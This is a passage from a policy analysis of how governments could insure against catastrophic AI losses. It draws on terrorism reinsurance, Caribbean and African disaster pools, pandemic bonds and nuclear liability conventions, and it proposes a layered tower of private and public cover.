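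This suggests a backstop displaces the least private reinsurance where losses are most correlated. An engineered pathogen, or the failure of one AI model across thousands of firms, would cause such losses. The Congressional Budget Office examined a program that would cover only nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks and leave conventional terrorism to private companies. A government could likewise limit an AI backstop to losses reinsurers refuse to cover and leave ordinary AI errors to the market.

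But insurers' refusal to cover a loss may not last. The broker Marsh told the Treasury that several insurers now sell separate policies for these attacks, and most groups of insurers have recently increased the share of their property cover that at least partly includes such attacks. An AI law should therefore not define a permanent list of uninsurable losses.

### How share prices reacted to the law

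*An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* (Brown, Cummins and colleagues, 2004) tested whether investors expected the American program to help the industries it was meant for. It examined 13 events between October 2001 and November 2002 that made the law more or less likely to pass. For each company, it used 250 or 400 earlier trading days to estimate how the shares normally moved with the market. It measured the abnormal return, which is the part of the share price change around each event that the market's movement didn't explain.

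From five trading days before the Senate passed the bill to five days after, the average abnormal returns for insurance companies were:

- Property and casualty insurers: −2.95 percent
- Life insurers: −4.68 percent
- Insurance agents and brokers: −5.03 percent

Banks, transport companies and real estate investment trusts also lost value, and construction firms showed no significant change. The banks and real estate trusts had gained value in December 2001, when negotiations over the bill collapsed. Investors in these industries seem to have disagreed with President Bush's promise that the law would help the economy.

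Brown and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The law took away insurers' right to refuse terrorism cover, investors may have expected less generous government rescues once a formal program existed, and free reinsurance may have delayed a private solution. Only the last is crowding out, and we can't tell it apart from the other two by looking at share prices.

Some of the results are also puzzling. Life insurers, which the law didn't cover, lost more than property insurers, and transport shares rose after several events that made the law more likely. The Senate vote and the president's signature were six days apart, so the measurements for the two events overlap. The study is good evidence that investors weren't enthusiastic about the law, but weak evidence of how the law affected reinsurance.

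Brown and colleagues also predicted that a price of zero "virtually guarantees" that private reinsurance would not return while the program lasted. They were wrong about the losses that insurers keep, for which insurers now buy tens of billions of dollars of cover. Their prediction has been more accurate for the government's 80 percent share.

Some evidence suggested that private companies would have recovered without help. Commercial insurance prices were already rising more slowly in the third quarter of 2002, before the federal terrorism backstop became law. After Hurricane Andrew and the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California, new capital entered the industry and reinsurance prices eventually fell without a federal reinsurance program. But insurers had much less to guide them on terrorism than on storms and earthquakes, which they had models for.

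### What happened as the state's share shrank

If insurers had depended on the generous early terms, cover should have become scarcer or more expensive as Congress tightened them. Howard Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan, whose study Torregrosa cites, estimated that the average deductible rose from 6 to 20 percent of an insurer's net worth between 2003 and 2007. Rating agencies become concerned when a loss could exceed about 10 percent of net worth.

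Yet more firms bought terrorism cover, and its median price fell from $56 per $1 million of insured value in 2003 to $47 in 2006. The government had probably been covering more than it needed to. However, there was no major attack in those years, and property and casualty insurers' net worth rose from about $285 billion to $487 billion, so they could afford to bear more of the risk.

Private companies also need customers who will pay an unsubsidized price. Holtz-Eakin (2005), testifying for the CBO, said that below-market rates had raised take-up mainly in places at high risk of attack. Michel-Kerjan and Burkhard Pedell, also cited by Torregrosa, compared corporate demand across countries and found that only 3 percent of eligible German firms had bought cover from Extremus in 2006, or 12 percent when weighted by size. Similar cover cost about twice as much in Germany as in the United States.

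The comparison is rough, because the American figures come from a broker whose clients are mostly large, and Extremus insures only large risks. But it shows that reinsurers might not take over whatever the state gave up. If customers refuse to pay the full price, the amount of insurance will shrink instead.

### Predictions of a market without the program

PropertyCasualty360's *Study Details TRIA's Economic Impacts* (2006) describes a study that industry trade groups commissioned from the consulting firm Analysis Group on what would happen if the law expired in 2005. Analysis Group argued that limiting insurers' catastrophic losses had improved the market for terrorism cover. But the CBO, which had no money at stake, thought the program made the industry less likely to find other ways to insure terrorism, according to Treasury & Risk's *CBO Calls TRIA Unnecessary* (2005). Insurance industry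 sources called the CBO's analysis flawed.

Ten years later, during the program's short lapse, the Congressional Budget Office predicted that most insurers would keep covering conventional attacks, because customers who couldn't get terrorism cover might take their other business elsewhere. For most insurers, possible losses from an attack were 8 to 12 percent of capital, below the 20 percent they generally treated as a limit. The office expected insurers to buy more private reinsurance, but not enough to replace all the federal cover. It also expected prices to rise and some businesses to lose or drop their insurance.

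Naamane expects insurers to limit their cover or leave some markets if the program ended, but she adds that they might instead try to increase capacity, which would be consistent with crowding out. Her 2025 testimony repeats a finding that the GAO published in 2020, based on earlier reports and interviews with people in the industry, many of whom benefit from the program. The finding is evidence of what they expect, and nobody has tested it.

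The Congressional Budget Office's prediction is the most believable of these. It implies that the American program displaces some private reinsurance, but less than the amount of coverage it provides.

### How Pool Re returned risk to reinsurers

Pool Re has bought private retrocession since 2015. Its 65 reinsurers now provide about £42 million each on average, and Artemis reports that they cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as well as bombs.

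This is the best evidence that a public scheme can get private companies to take on a risk they would otherwise avoid. The reinsurers know their maximum loss, and they rely on Pool Re to collect data from more than a hundred insurers and handle the claims. A British AI scheme could sell a fixed layer of its risk in the same way, even if no reinsurer would accept unlimited losses from a single AI model.

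Pool Re's purchase of retrocession from 65 reinsurers doesn't prove that it has increased private capacity overall. Members must reinsure all their eligible terrorism business with Pool Re, so a private company can't compete for individual parts of that business. *CBO confirms private insurers could take on way more terrorism risk*, from the R Street Institute, an advocacy group, describes growing competition from insurers outside Pool Re at a time when reinsurance was cheap. Some of those 65 reinsurers might have sold cover directly to British insurers if Pool Re hadn't stood between them. Pool Re also operated for 22 years before it bought any retrocession, and nobody knows how much sooner reinsurers would have come back if it had asked them.

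### The missing comparison

In 2002 the CBO asked whether private insurance would rebound quickly without federal intervention. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act that November, so researchers have never been able to observe the same market in the same years without the program, which is the comparison they most need.

The absence of large attacks makes the problem worse. If reinsurers sell twice as much terrorism cover after ten quiet years, the backstop may have reassured them, their fear may have faded, or they may have had more capital to invest, and the rise in capacity would look the same in each case. Another attack on the scale of September 11 would show whether reinsurers stay in the market, but by then it would be too late to redesign the program.

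### What to measure for AI

An AI backstop would begin with a much smaller private market. OpenAI reportedly found only about $300 million of cover. One new reinsurer offering $200 million would greatly change the totals, whatever the government did. A company that planned to enter but gave up when it heard about free public cover would not appear in the data.

A backstop could also easily crowd out private reinsurance. Reinsurers usually start with small amounts of a new risk and learn from the claims. If free public cover began at $50 million per insurer, it would pay most of the losses that reinsurers could learn from.

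A regulator should collect three figures every quarter, separately for losses below and above the point where the state starts to pay:

| Measure | Possible sign of displacement | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that reinsurers offer | Offers stop just below the state's layer | Reinsurers fear larger losses |
| Price per $1 million of cover | Insurers reject reasonable quotes for losses that the state covers more cheaply | Insurers think the risk is lower than reinsurers do |
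| Number of reinsurers that quote | Companies withdraw only from the state's layer | They merge or run short of capital |

The regulator should count offers as well as purchases, because a reinsurer may offer cover that nobody buys. It should also avoid relying on total premiums, which depend on prices as well as the amount of cover sold. The Federal Insurance Office reports that American cyber premiums fell 7.1 percent in 2024, largely because prices fell. They then rose nearly 11 percent in 2025, when insurers sold many more policies despite lower prices.

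Records of private reinsurance offers should start before legislators propose a backstop. Investors reacted to news about the American law more than a year before it passed, and reinsurers may likewise offer less cover as soon as free government cover looks likely. The government could also open the backstop to cyber policies a year before property policies, and apply any duty to cover AI losses on the same timetable. If private offers then fell only for cyber policies, the backstop would be a likely cause, although reinsurers might also have moved capital from cyber to property.

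Charging for the cover would test for displacement more directly. Brown and colleagues describe a Clinton administration proposal to auction federal reinsurance for natural disasters. The government would have set a minimum price high enough to pay for expected losses, expenses and a risk premium, so that private companies could undercut it.

Suppose the state sells a $1 billion layer of AI cover and estimates a one percent chance each year of having to pay all of it. It charges $30 million a year, which is the $10 million expected loss plus $20 million for risk and expenses. If a reinsurer offers the same cover for $25 million, insurers will buy from it, and the state will learn that it can withdraw from that layer. If the state gave the cover away, insurers would turn down even an $11 million offer, and the state would not find out that private reinsurers were willing to provide the cover.

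Torregrosa warns that auctions are expensive to set up and suit longer programs better than temporary ones. If only a few AI insurers bid, they might all offer the minimum. A simpler method is to try to sell part of the state's risk to private reinsurers every year. The Congressional Budget Office notes that Australia's purchases of private reinsurance give the government an indication of what its own cover is worth. An AI scheme could ask for quotes on a tenth of its layer each year and publish the amounts and prices offered. Once enough reinsurers compete for the business, it could raise the level of losses at which the state starts to pay.

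## Share the loss between countries

A national backstop pays for losses at home with money raised at home. This suits bombings better than AI failures, because a model trained in California could fail in Nairobi, Lisbon and Seoul on the same morning. The countries that lose the most may also have no AI developer to charge for the backstop.

The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 followed this pattern, though it didn't involve AI. Within a day, it had infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries, according to Chatham House (2026). It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and the world about $8 billion. Britain reformed its handling of cyber crises afterward, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready. Pool Re would pay nothing for a repeat, since the attack caused no physical damage, and the American program covers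 damage abroad only in a few special cases.

Suppose a defective American model causes $100 billion of insured losses, $60 billion of them outside the United States. A surcharge on American developers could repay the US Treasury for its share of the domestic losses. Other governments would have to raise their share of the $60 billion from their own insurers and taxpayers, or sue a foreign company. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) explains that suing is hard because it may be unclear which country's courts and laws apply, and because countries compensate the same injury differently. If a Southeast Asian firm builds a medical chatbot on an American open model and the chatbot gives bad advice, the local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is not. Some countries also have too few insurers for a national backstop to work through.

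Governments already share other losses across borders. Some buy insurance together before a disaster, and some promise to pay into a common fund after one.

### CCRIF: governments that insure together

The Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF) opened in 2007 in response to Hurricane Ivan in 2004. The World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes' *Natural Catastrophes Insurance Cover Individual System Summary Updates* (2026) lists 39 members in July 2026: 19 Caribbean governments, four Central American governments, 15 electricity and water utilities, and one tourist attraction.

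Members buy yearly parametric policies against storms, earthquakes and heavy rain. After a hurricane, CCRIF uses a computer model to estimate the member's loss from the wind and storm surge. If the estimate exceeds the policy's attachment point, CCRIF pays without sending anyone to inspect the damage. According to Artemis, CCRIF's chief executive says it has made 82 payments totaling $483 million, each within 14 days.

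Grenada paid $1.83 million for its 2025/26 cover, according to WEE FM's *Grenada Renews Disaster Risk Insurance With CCRIF SPC*. It had received $44 million after Hurricane Beryl in July 2024, about 24 years of premiums at that price. Jamaica received about $92 million after Hurricane Melissa in October 2025, and Insurance Journal reports that it could count on the money from its storm policy three days after the hurricane. But the $92 million was a small part of what Jamaica needed. The British High Commission (2026) puts the country's early-response money at $662 million from all sources, and the reconstruction money it later secured at more than $6 billion. CCRIF says it was designed to provide cash to start a recovery, not to cover the whole loss.

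The figures below come from CCRIF's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), with the totals for its six portfolios added together.

| 2024/25 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Premiums | $62 million |
| Payments to members | $122 million |
| Most that all the policies could pay | $1.27 billion |
| Losses CCRIF bears before its reinsurers | $63 million |
| Reinsurance above that | $349 million |
| Possible payments above the reinsurance | About $859 million |

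The report's details for each portfolio show that the $859 million is what CCRIF could still owe after its reinsurance ran out, although the summary describes it as reinsurance. CCRIF can promise this much because disasters rarely strike all its members in the same year. For its largest portfolio, which covers Caribbean storms and earthquakes, CCRIF estimates the chance of exhausting the reinsurance in a year at about 1 in 700. Even in 2024/25, when payments were twice the premiums, only ten of the 30 insured members received money.

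Donors also keep the price down. World Bank grants pay some of the reinsurance premiums, and Ireland has helped expand cover for fisheries. The World Food Programme adds to some members' policies, and the extra payout goes to the ministries that help poor households. So the $62 million of premiums understates the full cost of the cover.

### Malawi's drought and the wrong maize

African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, insures governments against drought. Malawi paid it $4.7 million for cover in the 2015/16 season, according to Climate Home News' *G7-backed insurance ‘too little, too late’ for Malawi drought, report finds*. The rains failed, and the government declared a national emergency in April 2016. But the insurer's model estimated that the drought had affected few people, so the policy paid nothing.

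Artemis' *African Risk Capacity in $8m parametric insurance payout to Malawi* describes how Malawi disputed the result and the insurer reviewed its model. The model assumed that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, but many had switched to a 90-day variety, and that season's rainfall was especially bad for it. After the insurer corrected this assumption, the model triggered a payment of $8 million.

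The money arrived in January 2017, nine months after the emergency began. ActionAid's *Malawi research should prompt re-think on insurance as quick fix* puts the cost of the drought response at $395 million and blames major defects in the model, the data and the process. African Risk Capacity maintained that its modeling software was robust and the crop assumption was at fault, according to KUTV's *Malawi to receive USD 8 Million Insurance Payout from African Risk Capacity*. Either way, the money came too late for people who needed food in April. The payment was also small, probably more because of how much cover Malawi bought than because of the model.

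Malawi still uses the scheme and received $11.2 million in August 2024 after another drought, according to AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024). At least three other countries were due payments for the same drought, so even weather can hit several members of a pool at once.

An AI trigger would probably go out of date faster than the maize assumption did. If a pool estimated losses from how many firms used each AI model, its figures could be wrong a few months later because customers had changed providers. The contract should set a deadline for members to dispute a result, and require the pool to pay part of the claim while experts check the result.

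### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa had shown how slowly emergency money arrived. Donor countries paid the premiums, and the world's poorest countries were insured. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) explains that the cover came from catastrophe bonds and from swaps, contracts that passed the same risk to insurance companies. Together they could pay up to $425 million, divided into two classes:

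- **Class A**, $275 million, covered influenza and coronaviruses, but could pay only 16.67 percent of its money for a coronavirus.
- **Class B**, $150 million, covered coronaviruses, Ebola and several other diseases.

The most the facility could pay for COVID-19 was therefore $150 million plus 16.67 percent of $275 million, or $195.84 million. It paid this amount in full, but only after the outbreak had met a long list of conditions:

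1. At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
2. There were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank.
3. More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
4. Confirmed cases made up more than 20 percent of the total.
5. Cases in the borrowing countries were growing exponentially.

The 12 weeks, counted from December 31, 2019, ended on March 24. The outbreak first met the growth condition on March 31, but AIR Worldwide, the company that checked the conditions, also needed data from the following week. It reported in mid-April that the outbreak had met every condition. On April 27 the facility's steering body divided the money among 64 countries, which got between $1 million and $15 million each. They had received all of it by the end of September.

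Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020) calls the facility slow and late, and notes that critics had long objected to its complicated rules. The Bank replied that when the outbreak met the payout conditions, the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62 percent of the world's total. It added that it had committed up to $160 billion to fighting COVID-19 in addition to the payment.

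The reply is weaker than it looks, because by April 24, three days before the steering body allocated the money, those countries had 35,195 reported cases, according to Artemis. That was more than seven times as many, and there were probably many more undetected infections. But the insurance was not a bad purchase for the donors, who had paid $107.2 million in premiums.

The facility also had a cash fund, which paid out for Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019 within days of the steering body's approval. Strict conditions protect bond investors from paying for outbreaks that fade away, but they delay help when an outbreak persists. An AI outage could bankrupt thousands of firms long before a 12-week waiting period ended. The Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020.

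### Paying by formula after a nuclear accident

States that join the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage pay nothing in advance. If a reactor accident happens, the country where the reactor stands must make sure that at least 300 million SDRs are available for victims, according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. An SDR is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, and at an assumed $1.40 each, this comes to $420 million. If the damage exceeds that amount, all member states contribute to a second layer:

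Second layer = 300 SDRs × members' total reactor capacity in megawatts of heat × 1.1

Countries with reactors pay the main part in proportion to their nuclear capacity, and all members share the extra tenth in proportion to their United Nations dues. At a total capacity of 400,000 megawatts, the minimum for the convention to take effect, the main part is 120 million SDRs and the extra part is 12 million, about $185 million altogether. A country with a quarter of the capacity pays 30 million SDRs plus its share of the 12 million, while a country without reactors pays only its share of the extra part. Countries with nuclear power therefore provide more than 90 percent of the money.

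Tran describes two other useful features of the nuclear conventions. The conventions make the reactor's operator liable without proof of fault and send all claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. An older European arrangement works in similar layers, with at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country responsible and €300 million from member states together.

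These agreements take a long time to set up. States adopted the supplementary convention in September 1997, but it did not take effect until April 15, 2015 (Occupational Health & Safety, *Nuclear Compensation Convention Takes Effect*, 2015). It first needed at least five member states with enough reactors between them.

### When every member claims at once

If one AI failure triggered every CCRIF policy in the same week, the pool would owe about $1.27 billion. It would have $349 million of reinsurance and, according to its May 2026 accounts, $141 million of reserves, so members would receive about 39 cents of each dollar owed. Adding members from Africa or Asia makes a storm pool safer, but it would do little for an AI pool if the new members depended on the same few models.

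Shared infrastructure causes the same problem on a smaller scale. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) reports that attacks on data centers in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighboring states that had no part in the fighting.

The nuclear formula fits AI better because countries pay in proportion to the activity that creates the risk. Suppose an AI convention has to raise $50 billion after a catastrophe. Countries contribute 90 percent in proportion to their computing capacity for training frontier models and 10 percent in proportion to their dues. The shares in the table are invented.

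| | Share of capacity | Capacity part | Share of dues | Dues part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70% | $31.5 billion | 20% | $1 billion | $32.5 billion |
| China | 20% | $9 billion | 20% | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| All other members | 10% | $4.5 billion | 60% | $3 billion | $7.5 billion |

If the United States and China stayed out, the other members' contributions would raise only 15 percent of the target. Even if both joined, the fund might not spread the loss much. A reactor accident usually leaves most member states unharmed and able to pay, but after a worldwide AI failure, every contributor would also have victims at home. The convention would then mainly move the cost from the countries where the victims live to the countries where the developers are based. There is a good argument that this is fair, but developer states would recognize that their contributions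 were compensation rather than insurance premiums.

Members would also have to agree on which country pays the first layer. A reactor stays in one place, but a company may train a model in one country and run it from data centers in another, and a customer in a third may modify it. Tran thinks choosing whom to hold liable may be nearly infeasible, partly because many firms that build on AI models are too small to bear large losses. The choice looks easier for frontier models, because few companies train them. The country where the developer is headquartered could pay first, though this would seem unfair if criminals abroad had removed the safeguards from an open model.

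### Who would certify, and who would join

The developer's home country would have the best access to evidence and the strongest reason to deny that AI was involved. The victims' countries would have an incentive to claim that it was. Stauffacher wants the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to review the thresholds that decide which systems a treaty on extreme risks covers. The panel could suggest experts, but reviewing thresholds periodically is very different from ruling on a disaster within weeks. An independent company could certify measured outages, as AIR Worldwide did for the pandemic facility, and experts from countries with no stake in the claim could rule on larger payments. The treaty would also have to require developers to hand over their records.

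States that develop frontier AI have strong reasons to stay out of a loss-sharing scheme. Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to cause mistrust and encourage both to leave other countries with the losses. If both joined, each would also help pay for accidents at the other's laboratories, which it probably couldn't inspect.

They might still join if the convention set one limit on their companies' liability and sent all claims to one court, protecting the companies from lawsuits in a hundred countries. Customers abroad might also be more willing to rely on the companies' models if they knew who would pay for a failure. Stauffacher proposes a different bargain, in which countries without frontier AI accept binding safety rules in return for access to the technology. He models it on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but warns that much of the Global South thinks the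 treaty's promise to share peaceful technology was poorly kept. Compensation could be added to this bargain, though he doesn't propose it.

A catastrophe might change governments' minds. Chatham House argues that countries cooperated after the 2008 financial crisis partly because it hurt all the major economies at once, and that they relied mainly on existing institutions. Countries with little say in those negotiations then had to accept the results. Governments that want an AI convention should therefore draft it before they need it, and include the countries likely to be harmed.

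Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for international AI catastrophe cover. Tran comes closest, suggesting that private insurers pay first, national funds second and groups of states last, but deliberately does not propose a specific design. For deaths and injuries, Tran points to the international programs that compensated people harmed by COVID-19 vaccines without requiring proof of fault, including in countries with weak courts.

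Countries without frontier developers could begin on their own by charging AI companies a percentage of their local sales and pooling the money. If 40 countries bought $60 billion of AI services a year, a 2 percent charge would raise $1.2 billion. After four years without a claim, the pool would have $4.8 billion, enough to pay each member $120 million even if all of them claimed on the same day. The pool should promise each member no more than this amount, which is somewhat larger than the payment Jamaica received from CCRIF after Hurricane Melissa. Like that payment, it would keep essential services running until other money arrived.

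## Assemble a backstop for frontier AI

A country where companies build frontier AI can, unlike most countries, make those companies pay for part of a catastrophe and use public money only for losses above their share. There are four published designs for doing this, and most borrow from the American system for nuclear accidents.

### The nuclear layers

Private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power on their own, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Trout and colleagues give the layers as they stand now:

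| Who pays after a reactor accident | Amount |
|---|---|
| The operator's private insurance | About $500 million |
| All nuclear operators together | About $13 billion |
| The government | Losses above that |

Operators pay into the middle layer only after an accident, so a company with a spotless record can still have to pay for an accident at a rival's reactor.

The government has earned a modest net income from the system. Trout and colleagues prefer it to the terrorism program, which they call a "straight subsidy". But any guarantee looks profitable in years without a catastrophe. If an AI catastrophe cost $100 billion, these layers would cover only $13.5 billion and leave the government to pay the other $86.5 billion.

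### Four designs for AI

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) stays closest to the nuclear model. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, the industry would run a shared risk pool, and the federal government would reinsure rare, extreme losses. Stetler also draws on crop insurance, flood reinsurance and medical malpractice. Unlike the nuclear pool, his would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe. Careful developers would then pay for their rivals' everyday mistakes, and the pool might be short of money when a large loss came. A pool that pays only above a high threshold avoids both problems.

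*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a government insurance scheme without private insurers. Any developer training a model with more than a set amount of computing would pay the government a fee for each training run, and the government would cover losses that no insurer could. To set the fee, the government would survey experts and developers about the odds of specified disasters, paying more for answers that proved more common than respondents had predicted. If the estimated chance of a $100 billion loss from one model were one in a thousand, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million. The fees would help pay for safety research.

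Trout leaves out insurers so that the government can influence developers' incentives directly. But his program has the government back developers' own liability, so a fee set too low would make them less careful.

By July 2026 Trout worked for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. The tower he and his co-authors propose gives private companies a larger role. Ordinary insurers would cover some of the loss, and frontier developers would insure one another through a mutual they owned. Catastrophe bonds would add money from investors. A new liability law could make the rest of the industry share whatever a bankrupt developer owed, and the government would pay the excess. In return, the government could demand security measures, disclosure and premiums. Some of the co-authors work for insurers, Anthropic or OpenAI, which might all gain from public cover.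 Not every co-author endorses every claim.

Trout and colleagues call the proportions of their tower illustrative. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think tank paper that recommends a similar structure, attributes to them an AI version with $500 million of private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Those figures resemble the first nuclear layer and Trout and colleagues' estimate of what private markets can bear. Legislators should treat these figures as untested.

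Reti and Weil would raise the money from investors. In their plan, published as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), each developer sponsors a catastrophe bond and pays investors a yearly coupon:

Coupon = expected loss + (risk multiple × expected loss)

Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 percent a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives the bonds a coupon of 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the bonds would raise $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. An independent index of safety practices would raise or lower each developer's coupon.

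They acknowledge that the 2 percent is a guess. Investors may also want more than 14 percent, because an AI catastrophe would probably make their technology shares fall sharply at the same time. Trout and colleagues doubt that bond prices would reveal much about the risk, because developers know far more about it than investors do.

### Two plans for cyberattacks

Proposals for a cyber backstop are the closest test of whether the terrorism programs can be adapted to AI. Like AI losses, cyber losses spread through software that thousands of firms share, and insurers have two decades of experience with such losses.

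In *Public-Private Partnership Approach to a Federal Cyber-Insurance Backstop*, Business Executives for National Security, an association of business leaders, calls on Congress to copy Pool Re. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a think tank, adapts the American terrorism insurance program.

| | Business Executives for National Security | Foundation for Defense of Democracies |
|---|---|---|
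| What it covers | Attacks that insurers exclude as acts of war | Losses that cyber insurers already cover |
| What opens it | An official declaration | Total industry losses above a threshold |
| Who pays | A pool funded by insurers, then the Treasury, which the private sector repays in full | Insurers' retention and co-share, then the Treasury up to a cap, with later surcharges |
| Condition for joining | A minimum security standard | Insurers share anonymous incident data |

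The Foundation argues that the terrorism program solved a different problem from the one in cyber insurance, because it restored cover that insurers had withdrawn. Cyber insurers still sell cover, but they limit it because one flaw could hit all their customers at once. Most cyber losses are also small and happen every day, whereas the terrorism program has never paid a claim. The Foundation therefore wants a backstop that pays only for very large, shared losses and doesn't require a finding about the attacker's motive.

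AI insurance in 2026 resembles both markets. Most policies still cover AI losses because they don't mention them, as in the cyber market. But state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to reporting that CSIS cites. The Foundation's simpler scheme may be enough unless insurers use those exclusions widely. In that case, reinsurance alone won't bring the cover back, and a government will also need to require insurers to include AI losses.

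The plans differ most on war. The business group wants its pool to cover attacks by hostile states because insurers exclude such attacks. The Foundation replies that insurers can't model them, and that a government wanting to cover them should sell the policies itself or pay for the damage afterward. Loss of control over an AI system is at least as hard to model. Insurers might accept a small, capped share of that risk, but they would charge heavily for the uncertainty. If they still refused, the government should insure the risk directly rather than require ordinary policies to cover it.

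### A tower for a $100 billion loss

The amounts in this tower are illustrative. The scheme reinsures the victims' own policies and then collects from developers. The table shows who bears the loss before any surcharges.

| Who bears it | Band of loss | $10 billion loss | $100 billion loss | $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer responsible | First $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
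| Insurers and bond investors | $5 billion to $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Developers' mutual | $10 billion to $40 billion | Nothing | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| State | Above $40 billion | Nothing | $60 billion | $960 billion |
| **State's share** | | **0%** | **60%** | **96%** |

The money would move in a different order. After a $100 billion loss, insurers would start paying hospitals and factories within weeks, using $5 billion of their own and bond investors' money and $95 billion from the Treasury. Investigators would then look for the developer responsible. If they found one, the developer would repay the Treasury $5 billion and the mutual would repay it $30 billion, leaving the state to bear $60 billion. The law should require the mutual to pay even if no developer is found, because otherwise developers would gain by making their models hard to trace.

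### Can each layer pay?

Only the largest companies could realistically pay the developer's $5 billion share. Anthropic could pay it from cash and has agreed to pay a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own balance sheet, according to CSIS. A small developer couldn't, so the mutual should guarantee its share and charge it in advance for the guarantee.

The $5 billion should also be a minimum. If it were the most a developer could owe, Anthropic's liability would be capped at less than 4 percent of its $131 billion in cash. The state should keep its claim against the responsible company's other assets and use anything it recovers to reduce the $60 billion.

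Whether insurers and investors could supply $5 billion depends on whose policies they cover, and they couldn't supply that much for one developer's liability. OpenAI reportedly found about $300 million in coverage. The newsletter article *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company. The first bonds might add another $500 million. Filling the whole layer with bonds would cost $500 million to $700 million a year at Reti and Weil's prices.

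Insurers do have the money for victims' policies, since $5 billion is only half a percent of American property and casualty insurers' surplus. The figure may even be too low. If each insurer's payments are capped at 15 percent of its surplus, insurers with a combined surplus of $33 billion would pay at most $5 billion. If the loss were spread across more insurers, they would pay more in total and the state would pay less.

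The mutual's $30 billion layer is the weakest part of the tower. It is more than twice the size of the nuclear industry's layer, and only a handful of companies would back it. If the five developers in the earlier examples together paid in $5 billion a year and the fund earned 4 percent, they would need about five and a half years to build it. Until then, the mutual would depend on its members' promises to pay later.

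Those promises are worth least after a catastrophe. If the responsible developer went bankrupt, the other four would owe $7.5 billion each, just as customers were leaving and regulators were ordering models offline. Together they would owe more than a third of that year's $80 billion in revenue. The mutual should therefore collect a growing share of its money in advance and require collateral from members for the rest. In the early years, the state should assume it may have to cover most of the mutual's layer as well.

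**The state** could easily borrow $60 billion in the United States, where the terrorism program already allows a federal payment of that size. The $960 billion in the last column is 16 times as much, so the backstop should have a cap, with automatic short-term relief payments for losses above it.

### Repaying the state, and the subsidy objection

If the law required the Treasury to recover the whole $60 billion at the American rate of 140 percent, the surcharges would total $84 billion, or $8.4 billion a year for ten years. That is equivalent to repaying a loan at about 6.6 percent interest. At an assumed borrowing cost of 4 percent, the yearly payment would be about $7.4 billion.

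A charge of $8.4 billion would take 4.2 percent of the five developers' assumed revenue of $200 billion. If revenue fell to $80 billion, it would take 10.5 percent, and the developers would also owe money to the mutual. Under the 3 percent limit suggested earlier, developers could repay the $60 billion with 4 percent interest in about 13 years if revenue recovered. If revenue stayed at $80 billion, the charge would cover only the interest and the debt would never shrink.

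For the $1 trillion loss, 140 percent recoupment would mean collecting $134 billion a year for ten years, or about 41 percent of all the premiums in the terrorism program. No government would collect that much, so taxpayers would pay for the catastrophe.

Critics can fairly call such a promise a subsidy to a risky industry. If the full $100 billion loss had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the state's $60 billion layer would cost an average of $600 million a year, before any compensation for bearing the risk. Later surcharges would recover some of this, but only from developers that survived.

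The state should therefore charge developers a yearly fee and deduct past fees from whatever they owe after a catastrophe, so that developers don't pay twice for the same cover. A fee won't remove the subsidy if nobody knows the right price, but it is better than providing the cover for free.

The objection also has political force. Leading House Democrats have drafted a resolution against rescuing AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself*, though they hadn't introduced it by late October 2026. The resolution concerns the collapse of an investment bubble, not an accident, but it usefully distinguishes the companies from "all harmed Americans", whom it would have Congress support instead. A backstop for victims' policies is compatible with that principle as long as the state pursues the developer afterward, but one that paid developers' debts would not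 be.

### Putting a price on an event with no history

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes starting cheaply, with an AI version of the Treasury's yearly exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from an imaginary terrorist attack. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part in the Treasury's exercise since 2017, and at least 90 percent of them respond. The whole terrorism program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

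An AI exercise would show insurers where their losses might pile up and give legislators figures for setting the layers. It would not be enough to set a price, though, because insurers estimate only how much an imagined event would cost, and a price also depends on how likely the event is.

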